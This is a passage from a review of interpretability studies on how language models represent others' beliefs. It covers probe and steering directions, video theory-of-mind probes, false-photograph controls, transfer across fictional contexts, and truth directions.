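Sadeghi and Becker also found that, within a single model, the direction that best detects a concept is usually not the one that best changes it. This bears on belief research because the direction of a belief probe is an obvious candidate for steering.

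They compared a whole range of directions by varying one number, λ:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, rescaled to length 1

Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the positive and negative examples. Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the formula gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons. With a very large λ, this correction disappears and w becomes Δμ.

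Suppose the average difference is (4, 2), and the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. With λ = 0, the formula gives (0.04, 2), which puts almost no weight on the first axis, where the noise is larger than the difference between the classes. With λ = 1,000, it gives a direction proportional to (1.8, 1), which is almost the same direction as the average difference.

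For truthfulness and sentiment, probing worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance per dimension. At that setting, the probing direction ranked a positive example above a negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the plain average difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times as large. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction would have a larger effect just because it was applied more strongly. For truthfulness, the best probing direction changed the answers only 21% to 64% as much as the average difference did. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect.

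If belief behaves like truthfulness, steering along a probe's direction could fail to change a model's answers even though the model uses the information the probe detects. Failed steering would then be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, unless the researcher had also tried steering with the average difference in activations. Ranking models by how well their belief probes steer them would also be unwise, because a direction that detects belief well and one that steers well may differ more in some models than in others.

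### Models that watch video

All the models so far take only text as input. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* applies the head-by-head probes to models that also take in images or video, and introduces a dataset, GridToM, for this purpose. Each of its 1,296 items pairs a short video of about 40 frames with a written account. The video shows two agents moving around a 10-by-7 grid with three rooms. An agent behind a closed door cannot see what happens on the other side, so the designers can control exactly what each agent knows. The items cover every combination of 27 maps, two starting positions, two orientations and six orders of movement, each in a true-belief and a false-belief version.

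That control is the main advantage over realistic video. In MMToM-QA, an earlier dataset of people in furnished rooms, a viewer often cannot tell from the video alone whether a person noticed a plate, so the right answer about what that person believes is uncertain.

The researchers probed two models of about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, at the last token. The models received seven frames from each video along with the text. In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes could predict the protagonist label from many heads between the middle and last layers, but not from heads in the initial layers. In a plot of one head in layer 28, the combinations of labels form four separate clusters. The pattern across layers resembles that in text models, except that here the predictive heads continue to the end of the network. The researchers suggest that the simple grid world makes the information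 easy to carry forward.

The probe's task differed slightly from the one in the Noor story. Some negative examples paired a story with the wrong conclusion, but others presented the wrong agent's perspective. A head could identify some of the latter by detecting that the perspective did not fit the rest of the input. This requires information about who can see what, but it does not require working out what an agent falsely believes.

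The sample was also small. Training and validation used 148 items, a quarter of them (37) for validation. If each item gave one validation example and all 1,024 of LLaVA-Next-Video's heads performed at chance, the best would still score about 76%. More examples per item would lower this figure, and chance cannot explain why accurate heads are common in later layers and absent from the first ones. But the small sample is a reason to doubt the ranking of individual heads.

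Whether the findings hold across modalities depends on where the information about belief comes from. In GridToM, the video shows the whole scene, and the text describes what each agent perceived. The part of the model that processes language could therefore track beliefs on its own, much as Mistral does with a written story. The researchers tested models' answers with video alone, but the main probes used both inputs. Probing the same heads without the text would show whether a model can infer an agent's ignorance from a closed door in the video. The researchers repeated the probes on MMToM-QA to see whether the method extends to more realistic scenes, but that dataset has the ambiguity that GridToM was meant to remove.

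*Video-Only ToM* by Liu and colleagues removes the written account, but its plots of LLaVA-Next-Video's activations compare right and wrong answers instead of belief and reality. The two studies also share a model. For video, there is reasonable evidence that the probing method can be used on two models and that its accuracy rises after the first layers. To show that such a model uses a lookback or a router, or that a belief direction found with text also works for the same scene on video, researchers would need the kind of activation swap they have so far made between written stories. GridToM is well suited to this because every false-belief item has a true-belief twin. A researcher could copy the last-token activations from the false-belief item to its twin, keep the question fixed, and check whether the answer changes to the room where the agent wrongly expects to find what it is looking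 for.

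## Whether the representation is about minds

Noor's false belief is one of many things in a text that can differ from reality. A painting can show a blue cup as green, and last year's map can leave out a new road. A model with a general method for handling descriptions that don't match the facts could pass most of the belief tests so far without representing anything specific to minds.

### Outdated photographs

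Psychologists have a control for this problem, the false-photograph task, which Deborah Zaitchik introduced in 1990. In a typical version, somebody photographs a café counter while a jug stands by the sink, then moves the jug to a shelf. Participants are asked where the jug is in the photograph, and the right answer is by the sink. As in a false-belief story, the answer depends on an outdated representation of the world, but here the representation is a photograph rather than somebody's belief.

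The label table for the Noor story applies here if we replace "Noor saw the swap" with "somebody took the photograph after the move". Whether a statement is true "according to the photograph" then follows the same exclusive-or pattern as the protagonist label. So even a probe that predicted the protagonist label perfectly would not show that the model represents a mind.

Sahin (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compared beliefs and photographs in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The study is an undergraduate thesis in cognitive science at Dartmouth College. It uses matched prompts that vary what an agent believes, what is true in the world and which answer is correct. The Noor story shows why these need separating:

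| Noor believes | The pitcher holds | Belief differs from reality | Answer about Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| oat milk | oat milk | no | oat milk |
| oat milk | almond milk | yes | oat milk |
| almond milk | oat milk | yes | almond milk |
| almond milk | almond milk | no | almond milk |

An attention head that tracks divergence from reality should have similar activations in the two "yes" rows, although their answers differ. A head that carries the answer should have similar activations in the two rows with the same answer. Sahin looks for such patterns with representational similarity analysis, which compares activations across prompts. Sahin's other method, causal mediation analysis, estimates how much a component contributes to the answer, usually by replacing the component's output with its output on another prompt.

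Sahin found a group of middle-layer heads that track whether an initial representation differs from the current state of the world. These heads affected the model's answers whether the initial representation was a belief or a photograph. A separate group of heads in later layers retrieved the answer, which resembles the answer lookback that Prakash and colleagues described. Sahin concludes that the model may solve false-belief tasks with a general mechanism for detecting when a representation differs from the world, and argues against the explanations that it uses circuitry specialised for minds or relies on memorised stories.

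This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it comes from one thesis on one model. It also doesn't rule out a representation specific to belief. A head outputs many numbers, so the same head could mark an outdated belief along one direction and an outdated photograph along another. Copying a head's output from a photograph story into a belief story would help test whether the directions differ. If they do, the copy should have little effect on the answer about the character.

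The comparison is also imperfect. An outdated photograph is arguably not false, because it accurately shows the counter when it was taken, whereas Noor's belief is about the pitcher now and is wrong. A signpost that points the wrong way would be a closer match, because it misrepresents the present but has no mind. If the same heads mattered for signposts, the case for a general mechanism would be stronger.

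### Paintings, dreams and yesterday

Steele and colleagues made a broader comparison in their companion study, starting from a disagreement in linguistics. Formal semantics uses different logics for beliefs, hypotheticals, fiction and the past. Gilles Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces treats them all as one operation, in which a phrase such as "in the painting" or "Alice believes" opens a context where things can have different properties.

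In a typical text from the study, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, and the last sentence mentions the cup again without naming a colour. Other texts replace the painting with a belief, a dream, a film, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical, a possibility or something a person said. Using distributed alignment search, the researchers trained an eight-dimensional subspace to make the model give the colour from one kind of context. They then applied it unchanged to other kinds and calculated a transfer index:

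index = (success on other kinds − success of a random subspace) / (success on its own kind − success of a random subspace)

They had decided in advance that an index of at least 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism.

| Model | Success on its own kind (%) | Success on other kinds (%) | Transfer index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100 | 81–85 | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 100 | 92 | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
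| Falcon3-3B | 100 | 79–84 | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

Random subspaces succeeded only 28% to 38% of the time, so a large part of the mechanism does carry over. But Qwen and Falcon3 only just passed the threshold on average, and each had at least one run below it. A subspace trained on the past also worked in 81% to 90% of cases for the future, a context that the original comparison did not include.

The researchers also tested whether the model represents belief differently from other contexts. Philosophers of language often treat belief as unusual because replacing one description with another of the same person or thing can make a true belief report false. Suppose Noor believes that her manager is upstairs, and her manager is the person who swapped the milk. It doesn't follow that Noor believes the person who swapped the milk is upstairs. If this difference shaped the activations, belief should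 transfer less well to hypotheticals than other contexts typically do to each other. In the intervention tests, it transferred slightly better, by 3 to 9 percentage points. However, the stories never replace one description with another, so they test only how the model marks a belief context, not whether it handles such replacements correctly.

The number of contexts in each story also limits what the transfer shows. When a story has only reality and one alternative, a subspace can succeed by encoding "not reality", much like Sahin's divergence heads. A story in which the cup is red in reality, green in a painting and blue according to Anna would be a harder test. The belief subspace would be selecting belief if it always produced "blue" there, and any alternative to reality if it sometimes produced "green". Steele and colleagues leave open whether two such contexts have separate routers.

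The researchers report separate routers for some combined contexts. For example, "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" introduces a past belief alongside her present one. The router for each belief had no effect on questions about the other. A painting described inside a belief gave a similar result. So models can distinguish between two contexts that both depart from reality, although the researchers trained these routers specifically to tell the two apart.

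The painting was the only consistent outlier, and its subspace transferred less well to other contexts. This complicates a simple reading of Sahin's result, because a painting is the context most like a photograph. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they differ in models, methods and tasks, but a depiction and a belief may have less in common than the word "general" implies.

The belief texts in the transfer test also state the belief outright. The smallest Qwen model could not reliably infer beliefs from what a character saw, so its transfer score is weak evidence about how a model solves a false-belief task. A separate test on Qwen2.5-14B did require inference. A subspace trained on colours the model had to infer for a belief almost completely controlled the colours it had to infer for a painting, with a transfer of 0.996. That test intervened at the colour word, where activations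 hold the colour itself, so it suggests that the model represents the two inferred colours in a common format, but not that it infers them in the same way.

### Tests borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have used the false-photograph control to find brain regions involved in thinking about minds. They record activity while people read stories about false beliefs and stories about false pictures, then look for regions that respond more to the belief stories. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach, called functional localisation, to language models in *On Emergent Social World Models*.

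One group of researchers wanted to know whether models use the same internal machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which is the interpretation of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. The two abilities could share much of their machinery (functional integration) or each have their own (functional specialisation). The researchers used GPT-5 to write 100 new stories for each condition, based on materials from brain studies. The stories cover false beliefs, communicative intentions, economic games and moral responsibility.

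For each number in a layer's output, they compared its values on target stories, which require reasoning about minds, and on control stories, which do not. The comparison uses Welch's t statistic:

t = (target mean − control mean) / √(target variance / n_target + control variance / n_control)

A localiser's result can depend heavily on its control stories. Suppose a unit's activation averages 2.0 on false-belief stories, 1.9 on false-photograph stories and 0.5 on descriptions of people's appearance, with 100 stories of each kind and a variance of 1. The unit looks strongly social when the descriptions are the control (t = 10.6), but not when the photograph stories are (t = 0.7). A unit that tracks any divergence from reality could therefore pass a localiser with one control and fail with another.

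Localisation and Sahin's method can produce different results for the same model without either being wrong. Localisation subtracts photograph stories, which leaves only what is distinctive about beliefs. Sahin looked for components that affect the model's answer and found a part that beliefs and photographs share.

Tsvilodub and colleagues report causal evidence for units that support theory of mind. Earlier work with a much smaller set of stories had found no strong evidence for such units. They call their overall support for functional integration suggestive. If they are right, the units are not specific to false-belief stories, but they might still support more than reasoning about minds, such as tracking objects or drawing analogies. The researchers examined those possibilities only in exploratory analyses.

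The behavioural evidence has the same ambiguity. Across 48 models from seven families, accuracy on theory of mind correlated with accuracy on pragmatics at 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language ability did. Those tests cover grammar and whether one sentence follows from another, so neither measures how well a model tracks a changing situation. That ability could improve performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics.

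They also predicted that accuracy would not depend on whether the task tested theory of mind or pragmatics, once the analysis accounted for the model. They found no difference, but the estimate was very uncertain. The credible interval ran from −0.74 to 0.67 on the scale of the analysis, where the gap between small and medium-sized models was 0.26, so a fairly large difference between the two types of task remains possible.

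### A few parameters and the order of words

*How large language models encode theory-of-mind*, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025, may offer stronger evidence of specialisation. Yuheng Wu and colleagues looked for the parameters that matter most for false-belief tasks by estimating how much a small change to each one would affect performance. They then excluded parameters that were also important for general language modelling. Petrova (2025) reports in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters* that changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters, or 70,000 in a model with 7 billion, substantially reduced theory-of-mind performance. Changing the same number of randomly chosen parameters had almost no effect.

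But the altered models also became worse at locating information in a text. Wu and colleagues traced both problems to rotary position embedding, a common way of giving attention heads information about word order. It rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. If a query at position m and a key at position n would otherwise point the same way, and both have length 1, their product for one such pair is

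q·k = cos((m − n)θ)

where θ is the rotation per token. With θ = 10°, the product is 0.87 for tokens three positions apart and 0 for tokens nine apart. Different pairs rotate at different speeds, and together they let a head favour certain distances.

The sensitive parameters correspond to the rotation speeds that the model relies on most. Changing them also disrupted the attention that models usually give to the first token, which absorbs attention not needed elsewhere. Petrova describes attention then scattering to irrelevant parts of the text, such as punctuation. The researchers did not find the same pattern of sensitive parameters in a model from another family, which encodes position differently.

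On balance, this supports a general mechanism more than a social one. To answer a false-belief question, the model must find one earlier word and ignore a competing one, so damage to attention would hurt performance even if nothing in the model were specific to minds. Excluding the parameters important for general language modelling does not rule this out, because the model can often predict the next word without looking up a specific detail. In a Stevens Institute of Technology news release, Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, similarly attributes the models' social inferences to built-in patterns for tracking the positions of words and the relationships between them.

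A false-photograph task would be a better control than random parameters. The researchers could exclude the parameters that matter for photographs and change those that remain. If false-belief performance still fell and photograph performance did not, the remaining parameters would be good candidates for a mechanism specific to belief.

### Four criteria for a belief

Whether a representation counts as a belief also depends on the criteria for belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four criteria for a model's own beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Steele and colleagues cite these criteria but take no position on whether their slot and router meet them. The last column below adapts the criteria to beliefs the model attributes to others.

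| Criterion | A model's own belief | A belief the model attributes to Noor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly matches the facts where the model could know them | Matches what the story implies Noor thinks, even if she is wrong |
| Coherence | Does not treat a statement and its negation as both true | Fits with her other beliefs, as far as she would notice a conflict |
| Uniformity | Has the same form across subjects | Has the same form across characters, objects and ways of forming a belief |
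| Use | Affects what the model does | Affects the model's answers about what Noor thinks and will do |

Researchers have tested accuracy more than the other criteria because protagonist probes measure it. The criterion is also stricter in one way for attributed beliefs. A model may get a fact about the world wrong because it never learned it, but the story supplies nearly everything the model needs to work out what Noor thinks. The best protagonist probes on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B reach around 80% accuracy, so many of their errors still need an explanation.

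Accuracy is a poor measure of coherence. Suppose a probe separately judges "The pitcher contains oat milk" and "The pitcher contains almond milk" from Noor's point of view, where only one matches her belief, and gets 78% of such statements right. It would never give both statements the same label if it always got both right or both wrong, but it would do so in 44% of stories if it never got both wrong. The belief-probing studies described so far do not report how often this happens, although researchers could calculate it from the same data. Perfect coherence would be the wrong target, however, because people hold conflicting beliefs and a model that removed every conflict would misrepresent them.

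Evidence is mixed on whether the representation is uniform. Zhu and colleagues found similar probe directions whether or not the story included what the character noticed, but only moderately similar directions across two datasets. Prakash and colleagues also found that pointer directions differed between datasets.

The four criteria set no upper limit on how broadly a direction can apply, but a representation of attributed beliefs needs one. A direction that worked for every character and every object would score very well on uniformity. If it worked just as well for photographs, paintings and past situations, it would represent something broader than belief. Showing that a representation is about minds therefore requires a further criterion, specificity, which the false-photograph control tests.

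Evidence about whether models use these representations comes from interventions. Swapping or removing the router, for example, changes answers about what Anna thinks. But people use their understanding of what others believe to predict what they will do, as well as to report what they believe. Steele and colleagues state that their stories do not test whether a model can predict actions, because every answer is a colour or another property of an object.

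An experiment in their companion study suggests that this gap matters. The text gave a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subspace trained to change the colour the model reported always changed it but never changed the person who would get the object. Another subspace always changed the person but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less complete in Falcon3-3B, where the subspace for reported colour also changed the person 49% of the time.

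These texts had only one context, so they did not involve false beliefs. If belief works the same way, an intervention could make a model answer that Noor believes the pitcher holds almond milk while the model still predicts that she will pour from it. A researcher could test this with BigToM's forward-action questions by training a subspace on questions about what Noor believes and checking whether intervening on it also changes the model's predictions about what she will do.

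### Whose truth does the oracle label measure?

Zhu and colleagues treated the oracle label as a measure of the model's own belief. A separate line of research looks for "truth directions", along which statements that are true of the actual world differ from false ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2024) calculated such a direction from the difference between average activations for true and false statements, and tested its effect with interventions. Collin Burns and colleagues (2023) found one without labels, using pairs made of a statement and its negation. If a probe gives the statement probability p and the negation probability p′, training minimises

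(p + p′ − 1)² + min(p, p′)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term rewards confident answers, which keeps the probe from assigning a probability of one half to everything.

This loss does not specify whose perspective the direction should follow. For the statement that Noor's pitcher contains oat milk, a probe that follows her beliefs gives p = 1 and p′ = 0, while one that follows the facts of the story gives p = 0 and p′ = 1, and the loss is zero in both cases. A probe trained this way on false-belief stories could therefore learn to track the character's beliefs, the facts, or the views of anyone else whose opinions are consistent. Steele and colleagues note, citing other work by Levinstein and Herrmann, that criteria based on coherence alone can be fragile.

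Labels avoid this ambiguity, but the oracle label still covers only the facts of the story. Steele and colleagues suggest that "reality" in their texts is related to a truth direction but is one of many contexts a question can select, like a painting or a belief. Reality does seem to be the default, since the models in their belief study gave the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases when the question named no context.

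A text can contradict what a model has learned. In the *Mechanist* experiments, for example, models sometimes gave the final's actual venue when asked what James believed. Most statements presented as true in ordinary text are true, so a direction for story facts would be hard to distinguish there from a direction for facts about the world. The two would be easier to distinguish in the story set on a Mars with oceans, if a second version gave the girl the correct belief about her world.

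| Version | "Mars has oceans" according to the girl | In the story | On the actual planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl thinks Mars is dry | false | true | false |
| The girl thinks Mars has oceans | true | true | false |

In either version, two of the three labels are identical, but no two columns match across both versions. A researcher could train one probe on BigToM's oracle labels and another on plain statements about the actual world, then apply both to these stories. If the oracle probe's outputs matched the story column and the other probe's matched the planet column, Zhu and colleagues' oracle heads would be tracking what is true in the fiction. If both matched the planet column, there would be a much stronger case for calling the oracle label a measure of the model's own belief. If both matched the story column, the supposed truth direction would depend on what the text presents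 as real.
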